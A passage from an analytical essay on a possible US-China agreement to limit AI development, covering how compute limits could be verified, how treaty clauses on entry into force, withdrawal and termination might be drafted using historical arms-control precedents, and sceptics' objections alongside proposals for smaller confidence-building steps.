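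Verification can be good enough without being perfect. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States on nuclear missiles in the 1980s, held that it only had to reveal a militarily significant breach in time to respond. How soon a breach must be found depends on the limit the two countries agree to. Suppose that American developers are seven months ahead, that both countries agree to work at half speed, and that Chinese developers secretly return to full speed without needing American help. If American officials discover the breach after six months, the American lead will have shrunk from seven months to four. Under a full pause, it would have shrunk to one. If American developers cheated for six months instead, China's deficit would grow to ten months under the slowdown and 13 under the pause.

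A moderate limit can therefore work with slower and cruder inspections than a strict one, which favours starting low on Amodei's scale. But under a moderate limit, inspectors would have to tell half speed from full speed, which is harder than telling a pause from full speed.

### Clauses for the fear of being the only one bound

International law already offers some protection against a rival that cheats. If one party to a two-country treaty commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. A government that keeps its promise is therefore bound only until it detects and can prove the other's cheating. Careful drafting can add protection at the start and end of an agreement.

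A treaty's entry-into-force clause determines when it becomes binding. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed at least 11 ratifications from parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of them, and took effect less than 16 months after it was signed. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must be ratified by all 44 countries it names. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and it has never entered into force. An AI agreement that waited for every country with a few thousand chips could end the same way. If it instead took effect once the United States and China had ratified it and inspectors had completed a first count of chips in both, neither country would be bound before the other.

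A withdrawal clause lets a country leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose. Finke reviews such clauses in earlier treaties and finds a mixed record.

| Treaty | How a party could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years' notice, taking effect after about 14 years at the earliest | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later |
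| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Notice citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many members do not recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Notice citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | Three months' notice, or expiry after ten years plus one extension of up to five | Russia suspended its participation, alleging American violations, and the treaty has expired |
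| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and left again |

For a limit on training compute, Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly gets enough chips to match the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have about that long before the other country could start training. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that an earlier study compared.

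Between the United States and China, the notice period would instead give the party that stays time to prepare. It would help less against a country that had prepared in secret before giving notice, as the Soviet Union did in 1961. Inspectors would have to keep working during the four-month notice period and look for new buildings, chip purchases and stored training data as well as forbidden training runs. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, citing the disputes such clauses have caused. But it is hard to imagine the US Senate or Beijing accepting a limit on AI that they could not withdraw from.

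Finke found that none of the treaties reviewed has a termination clause that would end it once it had achieved its purpose. Scher and colleagues propose conditions of this kind for ending an AI agreement, including a consensus among experts that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a single global development project under international monitoring. Finke considers a test based on safety progress the most accurate, but nobody yet knows how to write one. A test based on the number of AI incidents would be easier to apply but also easier to manipulate, because someone who wanted the agreement to continue could cause an incident.

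Finke proposes postponing the question. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The ozone treaties are a precedent, because governments first agreed to study the problem and negotiated the cuts later, although Finke's limits would apply from the first day.

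This default favours the less worried government, which could simply refuse to agree until the limit ran out. A fixed date also lets companies buy chips and save up ideas in advance, so development could speed up sharply when the agreement ends. Extending the limit automatically unless both governments voted to relax it would remove the first problem, but it would give the more worried government a veto and make the other less likely to sign. A compromise would be to raise the limit in small steps, with a separate vote on each, so that no single vote would decide the whole question.

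### The sceptics and the replies to them

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sceptics have three main reasons, some stronger than others.

The most familiar objection is distrust. Each government accuses the other of spying, and officials on each side would assume that the other's laboratories were cheating. But the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other no more in 1963, when they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Distrust is a reason to insist on inspections, and it is a decisive objection only where nothing can be inspected. It is therefore a much stronger objection to limits on the speed of research than to a register of large data centres or tests of released models.

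The inequality between the two countries is a harder problem, because Beijing will not sign an agreement that keeps it second. Japan did accept an unequal limit in the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. It accepted partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japanese nationalists bitterly resented the ratio, and the arrangement fell apart after about 14 years, though that would be a very long time in AI. An unequal limit can apparently hold for a while if the weaker party gets something in return, which for China might be chips.

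The American president is the most immediate obstacle. Trump rejects global rules, while China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. An agreement between the two governments is the only format that neither has ruled out, and Trump spoke warmly in Shenzhen of working on rules with Xi. He would not need a treaty, which requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Congress could approve an agreement by ordinary joint resolution, as it did with the 1972 US-Soviet freeze on missile launchers. However, Beijing knows that the next president could easily abandon an agreement that rests on Trump's goodwill.

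Advocates of small steps answer that the summits can be worthwhile without a comprehensive agreement. Some experts told the Associated Press in September that working groups could keep problems from escalating, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The two governments also agreed then to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Cold War arms control began with steps of about this size. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban.

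Similar steps on AI would require very little of either government. The two could agree that an AI agent breaking into the other country's infrastructure counts as an incident, name officials who can be reached at any hour, and hold a drill. They could exchange their shutdown tests and run them on each other's public models. More ambitiously, they could invite inspectors from a third country to try out chip counting at one data centre in Malaysia that Chinese companies already rent, so neither government would have to open a site of its own.

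Sceptics can reply that modest steps sometimes don't lead to larger ones. A hotline lets two governments announce progress while their laboratories continue at full speed, and China may value the dialogue mainly as a part of better trade relations. It also took the United States and the Soviet Union 24 years to get from their hotline to the 1987 treaty that let each inspect the other's missile sites, whereas Amodei warned of a swarm of agents within six to 12 months.

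Preparing inspections before politicians want them would reduce delays. In 1958, five years before the partial test ban, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. The United States then funded years of research on how to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, which helped make a ban on all tests thinkable by the 1990s. For AI, the equivalent preparation would be developing tamper-resistant chips, finding reliable ways to tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers, and giving inspectors practice. Finke suggests starting with something cheaper, a survey asking AI experts in both countries which risks they fear and which remedies they think would work. Engineers could start on all of this now, without a summit or an agreement by either government to slow AI development.
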